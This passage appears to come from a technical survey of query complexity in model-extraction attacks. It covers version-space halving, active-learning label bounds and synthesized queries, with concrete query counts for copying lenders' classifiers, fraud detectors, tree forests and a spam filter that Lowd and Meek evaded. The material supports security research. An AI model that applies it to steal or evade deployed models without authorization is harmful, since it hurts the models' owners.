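| One positive among 1,024 inputs | 10 | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |

XTD is a lower bound on membership queries, as *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (2012) also notes. Imagine an opponent who answers every query as the worst h would. The attacker can't stop while two hypotheses still fit, so by the time it does stop, its queries form a specifying set for h and number at least XTD. (If the last of these answers would leave no hypothesis at all, the opponent gives the opposite answer, and the count stays the same.)

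### Halving the version space

In 1995 Tibor Hegedüs showed that XTD also gives an upper bound. His attacker works in rounds. At the start of each round, it constructs a function h that gives every input the label assigned by most hypotheses in the version space. h need not belong to the class. The attacker then queries the inputs in a smallest specifying set for h, which has at most XTD members. If every answer agrees with h, only one hypothesis is left and the attack is over. If some answer disagrees, it rules out the majority that voted for h's label on that input, which is at least half of the version space. Each round takes at most XTD queries, and about log₂ N rounds are enough, so the total is at most about XTD × log₂ N.

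*A Survey of Quantum Learning Theory* (2017) gives slightly sharper bounds for non-quantum learners. Every exact learner needs at least on the order of max(XTD, log₂ N) membership queries, and some learner needs only on the order of (XTD / log XTD) × log₂ N. The lower bound and the simple version of the upper bound give a range of 10 to about 20 queries for the thresholds in the table, and 1,023 to about 10,000 for the class with one positive input. The actual number is at the lower end in both cases.

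Hellerstein and colleagues found a related characterization in 1996 for learners that also have equivalence queries. Such a learner can submit the majority vote as its conjecture, and any counterexample halves the version space. For the secret string, the majority vote is "reject everything", which explains why one equivalence query was enough. If the rules don't allow the majority vote as a conjecture, the learner can use membership queries to find an input where the vote is wrong. *Bounds in Query Learning* (2019) gives a limit of C × log₂ N queries, rounded up, and then improves on that limit. Here C is the consistency dimension, a relative of XTD.

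Wang and Dughmi tried to extend these results from finite classes to infinite ones, with an attacker that can query any input, and found that the natural version of XTD fails. They construct a class of functions with four straight pieces in which two well-chosen inputs always determine every label that matters, yet the number of queries an attacker needs grows as a power of 1/ε. Ruling out one hypothesis helps less in an infinite class, because many others may agree with it on every input that matters.

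One conjecture is that fast learning in infinite classes still depends on halving, so that a fixed number of queries must always be enough to eliminate half of the remaining candidates. It is stated without proof, alongside a series of finite classes that behave differently. In one of these, there are 10 groups of 1,024 inputs, and the target gives the label 1 to only one input across all the groups. Extra inputs outside the groups reveal either whether a given group contains that input or one bit of its position within the group. Twenty queries are always enough to identify the target among the 10,240 possibilities, not far above the 14 yes-or-no answers needed to tell that many apart. But the attacker may need five queries to eliminate half of them.

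### The greedy shortcut

Hegedüs's attacker has to find a smallest specifying set in every round, which can itself be hard. A simpler, greedy rule is to keep querying the input that splits the version space most evenly until one hypothesis is left. Dasgupta showed in 2004 that if all N hypotheses are equally likely, this rule's average number of queries is at most 4 ln N times that of the best possible strategy. For N = 1,024, 4 ln N is about 28.

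This guarantee only compares the greedy attacker with the best strategy for the same class, so the greedy attacker may still need many queries. Both need many when only one of 1,024 inputs is positive. Dasgupta also showed that on some classes the greedy rule needs more queries than the best strategy by a factor that grows with N.

Hyafil and Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the sequence of yes-or-no tests with the lowest average length is NP-complete, so the attacker probably has no way to compute the best strategy that is fast in every case. The greedy rule avoids that search, but the attacker must still count, for each candidate query, how many hypotheses predict each answer. This is easy for a thousand hypotheses, but for the 64-dimensional halfspace, the number of hypotheses in even the packed set is 234 digits long, so the attacker would have to use the geometry of the problem instead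 of a list.

### Searching for a tree compared with proving it

XTD and log₂ N describe the hardest target in a class, but a particular target may be much easier. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, therefore compare attackers target by target, with a method from the study of online algorithms called competitive analysis. An online attacker starts out ignorant and learns from each answer. An offline attacker already knows the target and only has to make enough queries to prove it. An online attack A is c-competitive if, for every target f,

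(queries that A needs for f) ≤ c × (fewest queries that an offline attacker needs for f).

The offline attacker is in much the same position as the teacher in the definition of the teaching dimension, except that the answers contain more than a label.

Khouna and colleagues attack decision trees and forests (collections of trees that vote), whose boundaries all run parallel to the axes. For each query, the attacker names an input and a box around it. The service returns the input's label, along with either a counterfactual inside the box or a report that there is none. Their attack, TRA, queries the centre of the box. A counterfactual shows where a boundary lies, so TRA cuts the box in two there and repeats the process on each part. If there is no counterfactual, the whole box has one label and needs no more queries. In their illustration, the first query is the centre of a unit square, (0.5,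 0.5), and the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), so TRA cuts the square at x₂ = 0.4.

TRA can need many more queries if it cuts in the wrong order. For example, a tree might first test income and then, only for high incomes, test age. If TRA finds the age split first, it cuts the whole square by age, so the income split lies in both halves and TRA has to find it twice. That takes three queries to find the cuts and four to confirm the resulting boxes, or seven in all. Khouna and colleagues count five for the offline attacker, two for the splits and three for the leaves.

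In general, let the tree have n splits at different values, with sᵢ of them on feature i, and let P be the product of all the (sᵢ + 1). P is the number of boxes that result if every split runs across the whole input space. In the worst case TRA needs P queries to confirm the boxes and P − 1 to make the cuts, so its competitive ratio is

(2P − 1) / (2n + 1).

In Khouna and colleagues' slides for the NeurIPS conference in late 2025, the denominator is n + 1 instead. That fits an offline attacker who directly confirms each of the n + 1 leaves of a single-branch tree with one query. The change roughly doubles the ratio. With ten features and three splits on each, P is about a million, and the ratio is about 34,000 with the earlier denominator and 68,000 with n + 1.

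They also prove that no attack that works purely by dividing boxes can have a better ratio, wherever in the box it places its queries, because an opponent can always arrange the tree so that the first split the attack finds is the last one in the tree. The proof doesn't cover other kinds of attack, which may have a better ratio.

The trees in their experiments were very different from this worst case. Khouna and colleagues trained random forests on COMPAS, a five-feature data set about reoffending, and averaged the results over five runs. TRA copied every forest exactly, using 74 queries for forests of 5 trees, which had 487 nodes on average, and 130 queries for forests of 100 trees, which had 6,855. Two earlier attacks that train a substitute on counterfactuals used 3,000 queries each. Their copies agreed with the forests on 98% to 100% of test inputs, with no proof that they were right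 everywhere.

Across the forests tested, the number of queries grew roughly as the number of nodes to the power 0.38, so doubling the nodes added about 30%. The paper attributes this slow growth to redundancy, since a large forest often computes the same function as a much smaller tree. The low counts also depend on the service returning the nearest counterfactual inside any box the customer chooses, which few owners would allow.

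### Few queries but a long computation

These bounds exclude the time an attacker spends computing between queries. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* describes algorithms that use few queries on any finite class of Boolean functions but take exponential time.

Encryption gives an extreme case. Suppose the target encrypts its input with AES, a standard cipher, under a secret 128-bit key and returns only the first bit of the result. There are 2¹²⁸ hypotheses, one for each key. As far as anyone knows, the outputs under different keys look unrelated, so each answer should eliminate about half of the remaining keys. After 148 queries, which would cost a cent and a half at Amazon's old price, the chance that any wrong key still fits is about one in a million. The attacker then has all the information it needs, but no known method of finding the key from those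 answers is much faster than trying the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys one by one.

Hardness proofs can also make an attack look less practical than it is. An NP-hard problem has no fast method for all cases (unless P = NP), but the cases people meet in practice may be solvable, as Vidal and Ferry (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. They cite speed-ups of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s in solvers for one common type of NP-hard problem. Faster solvers help an attacker without requiring any more queries, and the service can't see how long the attacker's computer runs. A lower bound on queries is safer for the owner to rely on, because it holds however fast that computer is.

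## How much can choosing which examples to label save?

An attacker often holds a collection of ordinary inputs, such as old loan applications, and only needs a copy that is accurate on similar inputs. This is a lower standard than exact recovery, but every query has to come from the collection. PAC active learning theory covers this case, comparing how many labels passive and active attackers need to reach the same error ε when both draw their inputs from the same distribution D.

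### The price of random labels

The number of labels the passive attacker needs depends on how flexible the hypothesis class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if it contains a hypothesis for every possible way of labelling them. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds on a line have d = 1, because they can give one input either label, but can't label the smaller of two inputs 1 and the larger 0. Intervals on a line have d = 2. For halfspaces through the origin, d equals the number of features, and letting the boundary move off the origin adds one.

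If the class contains the target, a passive attacker needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε labels. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) recounts the long effort to prove this. An attacker who chooses any hypothesis that fits all the labels needs at most a logarithmic factor more. Hanneke removed that factor in 2016 by taking a majority vote among hypotheses trained on overlapping parts of the sample. For a halfspace with 64 features and an error of 1%, d/ε is 6,400, ignoring constants.

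Rare inputs increase the number of labels an attacker needs when it chooses examples at random. Suppose the class shatters 64 inputs, one of which has a probability of 96%, while the other 63 share the remaining 4%. The labels of those 63 are unrelated, so the attacker can only guess the ones it hasn't seen. To reduce the expected error to 1%, it has to see about half of them, which takes around 1,100 random draws because most draws return the common input again. An active attacker also has to wait for the rare inputs to turn up, but it doesn't request labels for repeats, so it never needs more than 64 labels.

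### Querying only where candidates disagree

In 1994, David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner published the best-known method for skipping useless labels, which theorists call CAL after their initials. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) describes its only principle as never requesting a label the learner can already deduce. The attacker goes through its inputs one at a time. If all the hypotheses in the version space give an input the same label, the target must give it that label too, so the attacker skips it. If any two disagree, the attacker queries the input and discards every hypothesis that got the label wrong.

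*A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) points out that CAL ends up with the same version space as if it had queried every input, because the answers it skips would not have eliminated any hypotheses. For halfspaces, the attacker can check whether the remaining hypotheses disagree on a new input without listing them. It uses a linear-programming solver to find out whether some halfspace fits all the answers so far and labels the input 1, and whether another fits them and labels it 0. If both exist, the attacker queries the input.

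For the lender's cut-off, the inputs in dispute are those between the highest income that the target has rejected and the lowest that it has accepted. The i-th random input has about a 2/i chance of landing in this gap, so if the cut-off is in the middle of the range, CAL queries about 16 of the first 3,000 inputs on average. Bisection on a sorted pool of the same size takes 12 queries, so picking disputed inputs at random takes only about four more queries than picking the best one each time.

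### The disagreement coefficient

CAL saves a lot if the disputed region shrinks quickly. In 2007 Hanneke introduced a measure of this, the disagreement coefficient θ. Let the distance between two hypotheses be the share of inputs from D on which they differ. B(f\*, r) is the set of hypotheses within distance r of the target, and DIS(V) is the set of inputs on which at least two hypotheses in V disagree. Then

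θ = sup Pr[DIS(B(f\*, r))] / r, taken over all r > ε.

Hypotheses that are each wrong on 1% of inputs may be wrong on different inputs, so the share of inputs on which they disagree could be far more than 1%. θ is the factor by which that share can exceed the error rate of each hypothesis.

For thresholds, the hypotheses within distance r of the target are the cut-offs at most r above or below the true one, measured in probability. These cut-offs give different labels only to inputs between the lowest and the highest of them, and those inputs have total probability 2r. Dividing by r gives θ = 2, however small r is.

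A small θ leads to a small number of labels by a halving argument. Suppose the disputed region currently has probability Δ. The attacker queries inputs from this region until every surviving hypothesis is wrong on at most a share 1/(2θ) of it. By the passive bound, that takes on the order of 2θd labels. Outside the region the survivors are all correct, so their overall error is at most Δ/(2θ). By the definition of θ, hypotheses this close to the target dispute at most

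θ × Δ/(2θ) = Δ/2

of all inputs. Each round therefore halves the disputed region, and log₂(1/ε) rounds bring it down to ε. The total is on the order of θ d log(1/ε) labels, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) breaks the bound down in the same way, as the number of rounds times the number of labels in each.

The attacker can also tell when to stop by checking what share of fresh inputs is still in dispute. This check requires no queries, and the share is an upper limit on the copy's error. CAL doesn't reduce the number of inputs the attacker must collect, which is still of order d/ε. Near the end, with ε = 0.001, only about one input in a thousand is worth sending.

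Since θ depends on the class, the distribution and the target, researchers have to work it out for each kind of model. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound for decision trees, a kind of model that prediction services have long sold. θ can't exceed 1/ε, because a disputed region can contain at most all the inputs. If θ is close to 1/ε, the formula doesn't guarantee any saving.

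### Targets that hide the rarer class

Intervals on a line show how θ can get that large. Suppose the target answers 1 on an interval with probability p and 0 elsewhere. When r is less than p, every hypothesis within distance r of the target must overlap its interval. These hypotheses can differ from the target only on inputs near the interval's two ends, which have a total probability of at most 4r. Once r reaches p, the set also includes tiny intervals anywhere on the line, so for every input, some hypothesis in the set differs from the target. So θ is the larger of 4 and 1/p. It is 4 for an interval that covers 30% of inputs and 1,000 for one that covers 0.1%.

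Dasgupta proved that some targets are hard for any method of choosing examples, not just CAL. Divide the line into 1/ε intervals of equal probability, and suppose the target answers 1 on one of them and 0 everywhere else. As in the class with one positive input, each answer of 0 rules out only one candidate, so the attacker needs on the order of 1/ε labels. More unlabelled inputs don't help. The same happens with straight boundaries in two dimensions if the inputs lie on a circle, because a line can separate any small arc from all the other inputs.

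A fraud detector that flags one transaction in a thousand is a target of this kind. An attacker with a pool of ordinary transactions and no idea which ones look fraudulent needs 1,000 queries on average to find a flagged one, and about 3,000 to be 95% sure of finding one. If the flagged transactions form an interval and the attacker wants an error of one in ten thousand, two bisections can then find its ends with about 30 more queries. Nearly all the queries are used to find the first flagged transaction, but the total is still far below the tens of thousands of labels a passive attacker might need. An attacker who already knows of one flagged transaction, perhaps its own, can skip that search.

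*Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2012) proves that if the VC dimension is finite and the labels contain no noise, an active learner can turn any passive algorithm into one that asymptotically needs fewer labels, for every nontrivial target and distribution. This is compatible with Dasgupta's result because Hanneke fixes the target and then lets ε shrink, while in Dasgupta's example the interval shrinks along with ε. The fraud detector is a fixed target, so finding the first flag takes about 1,000 queries whether the attacker wants an error of one in ten thousand or one in a million, while the number of labels a passive learner needs keeps growing. An attacker facing one particular model is closer to Hanneke's situation, but doesn't know p in advance and so can't tell after 500 answers of 0 whether to keep going.

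Whether a class contains such targets depends on its star number. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains some hypothesis and, for each input in the set, another hypothesis that differs from it on that input but on no other in the set. Thresholds have star number 2, since only the nearest input on each side of the cut-off can change label on its own. The star number is infinite for intervals and for halfspaces in two or more dimensions. Wang and Dughmi restate a theorem from *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* that for infinite classes with a finite star number, the number of labels grows as log(1/ε) under every distribution. If the star number is infinite, the attacker needs on the order of 1/ε labels for some distribution and target.

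A bigger pool sometimes avoids this problem. In another of Dasgupta's examples, most inputs lie on a circle at height 1 in three dimensions, and a small share τ lie on a second circle at height 0. The target is a plane through the origin that cuts off a tiny arc of the first circle but cuts the second exactly in half, so both labels are common on the second circle. By bisecting on these rare inputs, the attacker can find which way the plane is tilted, and therefore where the tiny arc must be. The attack takes on the order of log(1/ε) labels, but the pool needs at least about 1/τ inputs to contain any useful ones. CAL would miss this shortcut because it queries disputed inputs in the order they arrive, and almost all of them come from the first circle.

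Dasgupta's splitting index takes this into account. Consider all the pairs of hypotheses that are still more than ε apart. A good query breaks up at least a share ρ of these pairs whichever answer comes back, and τ is the share of inputs that are this good. The attacker then needs at least 1/ρ labels or 1/τ unlabelled inputs, and a learner exists that uses about d/ρ labels. (Dasgupta calls that learner hopelessly intractable, so it serves only to prove the bound.)

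### Halfspaces when the data are well behaved

For linear classifiers, some distributions rule out the bad cases. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite algorithms that learn a halfspace through the origin with on the order of d log(1/ε) labels, up to smaller factors, if D is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is a concave function. Normal distributions are log-concave, as are uniform distributions over a ball or a box, but a distribution with two well-separated clusters is not.

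With 64 features and an error of 1%, d log₂(1/ε) is about 425, compared with 6,400 for d/ε. For an error of 0.01%, the figures are about 850 and 640,000. These figures omit constant factors, so they show how the number of queries grows but shouldn't be used as a query budget.

The result holds because neither class can be rare. If a log-concave distribution has its mean at the origin, at least 1/e of the inputs, or 37%, lie on each side of any flat boundary through the origin. Real classifiers usually have an offset, meaning the boundary doesn't pass through the origin. For example, a lender that rejects 2% of applicants has a boundary far from the middle of its data. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) cites a 2024 lower bound for this case by Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues. With normally distributed inputs, an arbitrary offset and a pool of m inputs,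 the worst targets require about d/(ε log m) labels, again up to smaller factors. A pool of a million inputs therefore improves on d/ε by a factor of perhaps 20, and squaring the pool size only doubles that factor.

Sharma also works out how much of the log-concavity assumption is necessary. For boundaries through the origin and an unlimited pool, two conditions on D are enough to keep the number of labels logarithmic in 1/ε. The first is that no flat surface through the origin holds a positive share of the inputs. The second is that every range of directions, or its mirror image, contains some of the inputs. If either condition is dropped, then for some distributions any attacker with a pool needs on the order of 1/ε labels.

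Ordinary business data easily break the first condition. If one column records whether an applicant owns a home, all the applicants with a 0 in that column lie on a single flat surface through the origin. Sharma's guarantee then no longer covers the attack, though the attack may still need few labels. Even when both conditions hold, the pool may have to be enormous. With three or more features, for any pool size fixed in advance, some distribution satisfies both conditions and still requires 1/ε labels. Heavy tails can cause this, and as the number of features grows, a pool of fixed size works only for lighter tails.

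### When the substitute's class lacks the target

All these savings assume that the problem is realizable, meaning that the attacker's hypothesis class contains the function the model computes. An attacker who fits a linear substitute to a decision tree has an agnostic problem, even if the tree always gives the same answer to the same input.

If the target answers 1 only between 0.3 and 0.6 but the attacker assumes a single cut-off, CAL does no better than bisection. If the first input is 0.5, CAL finds the same wrong cut-off near 0.3. If the first input is 0.8, the answer 0 rules out every cut-off below 0.8, and CAL produces a copy that answers 0 almost everywhere and is wrong on 30% of inputs. In both cases the disputed region shrinks to nothing, and the attacker's free check gives an error estimate close to zero.

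Let ν be the lowest error that any hypothesis in the class achieves, which is 30% in this example. An agnostic learner tries to get within ε of ν, for a total error of at most ν + ε. The copy's error can't fall below ν, however many queries the attacker makes, unless the attacker moves to a larger class. Nina Balcan, Alina Beygelzimer and John Langford published the first general algorithm for this problem, A², in 2006. It discards a hypothesis only when its observed error exceeds another hypothesis's by more than chance can explain. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, notes that A² provably never does significantly worse than passive learning.

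This caution costs many more labels. Telling a hypothesis with error ν from one with error ν + ε is like telling apart two coins with slightly different biases, and takes on the order of ν/ε² labels when ν is larger than ε. For a whole class the passive count is about dν/ε². An active attacker can do better because the hypotheses still worth considering all have errors near ν, so any two of them differ on at most about 2ν of the inputs. Together they dispute a share of order θν, and the attacker needs labels only for that share of its sample. Multiplying the two gives

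θ d ν²/ε² + θ d log(1/ε).

The second term is the number of labels needed in the realizable case. The first term dominates once ε is well below ν, and halving ε then quadruples the number of labels, as it does for a passive attacker. Matti Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that no algorithm can avoid the ν²/ε² dependence in general.

For the next two decades, no one knew whether the θ in the first term was also unavoidable. If θ is as large as 1/ν, it cancels the saving. In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, Hanneke (2025) showed that it is avoidable, giving an algorithm whose leading term contains no θ or similar factor. That term is smaller than the passive count by a factor proportional to ν for every hypothesis class. Hanneke and colleagues say the algorithm adaptively isolates the regions of input space that contribute most of the variance.

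Suppose the best linear substitute for some decision tree agrees with it on 95% of inputs, so that ν = 0.05, and the attacker wants to come within one percentage point of that, so that ε = 0.01. With d = 64, dν/ε² is 32,000 and dν²/ε² is 1,600, ignoring constants as before. Hanneke's result guarantees this twentyfold saving from choosing examples whatever θ is, while the older bound guaranteed no saving for a class with θ above 20. The saving doesn't grow as ε shrinks, unlike the exponential saving for thresholds. Dasgupta's bad cases also remain. If ν = 0, the leading term vanishes, but for short intervals the lower-order terms must still be of order 1/ε.

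These bounds allow for targets that answer at random. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) examines how much fixed answers help a passive learner. The result depends on the class's diameter K, the largest number of inputs on which two of its hypotheses differ. If K is infinite, as it is for halfspaces over real-valued features, fixed answers don't remove the 1/ε² from the worst case, because a complicated rule applied to inputs that never repeat can look random. If K is finite, the learner can memorize the answers it has seen, and the number of labeled examples needed falls to about K^(1/3)/ε for a fixed VC dimension and confidence.

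The active version of this problem, the one an attacker on a deterministic service faces, is still open. Ben-David and colleagues mention only the simplest case, a class of two hypotheses, where K queries are always enough because the attacker can query every input on which the two differ. With K = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, that is 1,000 queries, compared with around 10,000 random labels even before constant factors.

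### Inputs unlike the pool

The error in these bounds is an average over D, the distribution the attacker sampled from. Suppose the attacker's loan applications all come from people who earn between 20,000 and 40,000 a year, and the lender's cut-off is 60,000. The lender rejects all of them, so a copy that rejects everyone makes no mistakes on the pool, even though it is wrong about applicants who earn more than the cut-off.

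In the realizable case, the attacker can see where the copy is unreliable. Outside the disputed region, all hypotheses that fit the answers agree, so the copy is right about any input from any source. In the lending example, everything above 40,000 is still in dispute. That region has no weight under the attacker's D but could contain most of another lender's customers. Queries from the pool cannot shrink it, but an attacker who could make up applications could find the cut-off by bisection.

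## What is gained by inventing queries instead of picking them from a pool?

An attacker whose pool contains no loan applications near the lender's cut-off can invent some. Inventing queries can also reduce the number of labels needed, even when the pool is a perfect sample of the inputs that matter.

### Queries from outside the data

Suppose 1,000 inputs lie evenly spaced on a circle, and the target is a straight line that cuts off exactly one of them. An attacker who can query only these inputs may need 999 queries, as in the earlier examples with one positive input.

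An attacker who can invent inputs starts far outside the circle. A million radii away, the line's exact position hardly matters, and the target answers 1 in almost exactly half of all directions. One query shows which of two opposite directions gets a 1. Nine more queries repeatedly halve the half-turn between them, until the direction where the answer changes is known to within about a third of a degree. The input that the line cuts off must lie a quarter-turn from that direction, which leaves at most two candidates, and one more query decides between them, for a total of 11.

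Wang and Dughmi prove that this kind of saving is also possible without the circle or far-away inputs. For straight boundaries in a unit square, order log(1/ε) invented queries are enough under every distribution, while a pool can require order 1/ε. Their proof uses the fact that if the target labels three inputs 1, it must also assign 1 to everything in the triangle between them. A few well-placed queries therefore determine the labels of a fixed share of the inputs, and the attacker repeats this on the rest. The attacker still needs unlabelled samples from D to know where accuracy matters, but it doesn't have to query them.

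The proof is harder with more features. *Point Location and Active Learning* (Max Hopkins and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee close to the lower bound of d log(1/ε) queries for halfspaces under any distribution. The best earlier guarantee grew with d², although some methods had seemed to reach the lower bound in experiments.

An attacker who can't invent queries can partly compensate by knowing more about the target. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (Black, 2025) shows that if the boundary must have one of D known directions, an attacker can label a whole pool of n inputs with on the order of D + log n queries. For a rule that compares one unknown feature out of d with a cut-off, this is about d + log n queries.

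Inventing queries does not help for some classes. Wang and Dughmi find that intervals need order 1/ε labels whether the queries are invented or picked from a pool, because querying an input outside the interval does not show where the interval is.

In 1995 Dana Angluin and Michael Kharitonov showed, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that membership queries don't help a fast learner predict formulas that are an OR of ANDs. Either random examples are already enough, or no fast learner succeeds even with membership queries. Their argument relies on something like a digital signature. Suppose every natural input carries a valid signature, and the target answers 0 to any input without one. The attacker can reuse signed inputs but can't sign a new one, so every input it invents gets the answer 0. The obstacle is computing time, since an attacker with unlimited time could forge the signatures.

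### A rare class with many features

The gap also appears with normally distributed inputs, a less awkward case than the circle. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025), in *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, study boundaries with any offset, so one label may be rare. Let p be the share of inputs with the rarer label.

With a pool, the attacker needs about 1/p queries to find the first rare input. The second takes almost as many, because random inputs with many features are nearly at right angles to one another, so finding one rare input barely helps to locate the others. With 64 features, a typical pair is only about 7 degrees away from a right angle. The attacker needs about d rare inputs before their average points in roughly the right direction. Finding them takes about d/p queries in total, not counting the modest saving of log m that a pool of m inputs allows.

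An attacker who can invent inputs needs only one rare input to start. The attacker can bisect the line between that input and an ordinary one to find a point on the boundary, then probe around that point. Diakonikolas and colleagues give a method that takes about 1/p + d queries, up to powers of log(1/ε). It also works when the target is not exactly a halfspace, with error at most a constant multiple of the best halfspace's error, plus ε.

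For a fraud detector with 64 features that flags one transaction in a thousand, an attacker who picks queries from a pool of a million transactions needs on the order of 3,200. An attacker who invents queries needs about 1,700, including 1,000 to find the first flagged transaction. Starting with a few flagged transactions reduces the inventing attacker's total to about 700 but saves the pool attacker very little. These figures leave out constants, so the twofold gap between the first two may not be real. The saving from starting with flagged transactions is more reliable because they remove a whole term from the formula.

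Far-away queries could avoid the search for a rare input, as they did for the circle, but only if the target is linear everywhere. Suppose the target behaves like a halfspace on ordinary inputs, but its labels on extreme inputs are arbitrary. Extreme inputs are so rare that they hardly affect the copy's error, but querying them reveals nothing about the halfspace. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the 1/p term is then essentially unavoidable.

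### Questions that people can't answer

Invented queries can work poorly when a person has to label them, as Baum and Lang reported in their 1992 paper on synthesized characters, *Query learning can work poorly when a human oracle is used*.

People label invented queries least reliably near the point where the label changes, which is where the learner needs the most precise answers. To bisect between an image of a 3 and an image of an 8, the learner asks about a blend of the two, then about a blend closer to that point. Each blend is harder to recognize than the one before, and a single wrong answer makes the learner continue searching in the wrong half.

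A prediction service that adds no randomness gives a blended image the same label every time, even when the image is very close to the boundary. Such services sell access to labels for arbitrary synthetic points, although Black calls this kind of access unrealistic in many contexts.

### Searching one feature at a time

Lowd and Meek extended bisection to linear classifiers with any number of continuous features. The attacker starts with one input from each class. Suppose the target outputs 1 when 2x₁ + x₂ is above 6, and the attacker has (4, 2), labelled 1, and (0, 0), labelled 0.

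1. Change the first input into the second, one feature at a time, until the label switches. Here (0, 2) already gets a 0, so x₁ matters and has a positive weight. Only the ratios between weights affect the labels, so the attacker can set this weight to 1.
2. Bisect along x₁ to find the boundary. With x₂ = 2, it lies at x₁ = 2.
3. Step back by 1 along x₁, to (1, 2). This input is now exactly 1 short of the cut-off.
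4. For every other feature, search for the change that makes up the shortfall. The answer switches when x₂ has risen by 2, from 2 to 4, so each unit of x₂ is worth half a unit of x₁.

The copy is x₁ + 0.5x₂ > 3, which is the target divided by two. In practice each search stops at a chosen precision, so the attacker recovers every weight to within a factor of 1 + ε. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of features and to the logarithm of the precision. Features with very small weights take longer because the attacker has to move further to see any effect.

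The method depends on being able to change a feature by any amount. In Lowd and Meek's spam filters, each feature recorded only whether a message contained a certain word, so it had just two possible values. Lowd and Meek proved that with such yes-or-no features, even determining whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete. They therefore settled for finding a message that gets past the filter with few changes.

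The median attack took 261,000 queries against a naive Bayes filter and 119,000 against a maximum entropy filter. The filters had almost 290,000 features, and the simulated spammer could add or remove 23,000 dictionary words. Limiting the spammer to the 1,000 most common words reduced the medians to 25,000 and 10,000 queries. The attacks typically found a message that needed 11% to 17% more changes than the best possible one, and they didn't give the spammer a copy of the filter. Lowd and Meek say they designed the algorithms to be easy to analyse and didn't try to minimize queries.

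### Cutting the version space across its longest axis

Searching each feature separately wastes information, since a query that changes all the features at once can narrow down all the weights. The ideal query would cut the version space in half. For a halfspace through the origin, the version space is the patch of the unit sphere containing every weight vector w consistent with the answers so far. After a few dozen queries, this patch has many sides, and measuring its area in high dimensions is too slow.

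Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2015), in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis*, replace the patch with a simpler shape, an ellipsoid. After each answer, their method finds the largest ellipsoid that is consistent with all the answers so far and has its centre μ on the sphere. This is a convex optimization problem, which standard software solves quickly. A simplified version took four seconds with 200 features and 1,000 past queries.

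The next query x must be at right angles to μ. Candidates on one side of the centre then predict 1 and those on the other side predict 0, so either answer eliminates exactly half of the ellipsoid. Many directions satisfy this, and the method picks the one closest to the ellipsoid's longest axis.

The second step matters because the copy's error depends on the length of the version space, not its area. Suppose the remaining candidates form a sliver ten degrees long and a tenth of a degree wide. A cut along its length halves the area but still leaves some candidates almost ten degrees apart. A cut across the middle leaves all of them within about five degrees of each other.

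Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the method on random targets with d = 25, 50 and 75 features. They measured geometric error, the distance between the true and the copied w when both have length 1. The error after m queries was about e^(−m/(2d)), so halving it took about 1.4d queries. By the packing argument, any method needs at least about d queries to halve the error.

With 25 features and an error of 0.0001, the method used less than 3% as many queries as uncertainty sampling. This doesn't measure the gain over picking from a pool, because the version of uncertainty sampling tested also invented its queries, choosing them at random from all directions at right angles to the current estimate. The experiment therefore compares a well-chosen cut through the set of remaining candidate models with a random cut through roughly the same centre.

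Their separate argument against pools is that the pool must double in size every time the error halves. In the log-concave setting, an attacker with a large enough pool needs about as few labels as one who invents queries, so inventing them mainly saves the work of collecting inputs.

### Nine cents for 64 features

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used this method as an extraction attack. They trained linear classifiers on four standard data sets, hid them behind an interface that returned only labels, and implemented the attack in about 50 lines of code. The largest target, trained on images of handwritten digits, had 64 features. Copying it to a geometric error of 0.0001 took 900 queries, or $0.09 at Amazon's price at the time. Every attack finished in under two minutes.

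The packing floor for this case is 774 queries. The prices they report for larger errors imply the other query counts in this table.

| Geometric error | Packing floor | Queries used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 356 | about 470 |
| 0.001 | 565 | about 700 |
| 0.0001 | 774 | about 900 |

The attack stays between 110 and 140 queries above the floor throughout, so nearly all the excess comes from the early queries. After that, a tenfold gain in precision takes 200 to 230 more queries while the floor rises by 209, so a better algorithm could save very few queries here. Copying the target with 30 features, trained on breast cancer data, took 400 queries, against a floor of 356.

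In the experiment, the program stopped when the distance between the true and copied w fell below the chosen error, but a real attacker can't measure that distance. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried stopping once the copy had barely changed over several queries, which an attacker could do, and they report comparable results.

The paper compares the version-space method with Lowd and Meek's line search on the same kind of target. On the breast cancer data, the line search used 970 queries according to the text, or 940 according to the table, and ended with an error of 0.162. The version-space method used 400 queries, less than half as many, and ended with an error of 0.0001. On the digits, the line search used 1,879 queries and ended with an error of 0.665. That error puts the copied direction 39 degrees away from the true one, which would make the copy wrong on about 22% of inputs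 spread evenly in all directions.

The comparison therefore understates the version-space method's advantage at equal error, though it doesn't show by how much. Lowd and Meek's theorem allows any precision, so a longer search should have produced a better copy. The paper's table also lists slowdowns of 1.7 to 3.2 times for the line search, but these are relative to a third algorithm, which was run to an error of 0.01.

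### Curved boundaries and trees

A kernel support vector machine (SVM) can draw curved boundaries. It scores an input by how similar it is to selected training examples and labels it by the sign of the score. Tramèr and colleagues had attacked such models by repeatedly training a substitute and querying inputs near the boundary, which they found by bisection, using one query per step.

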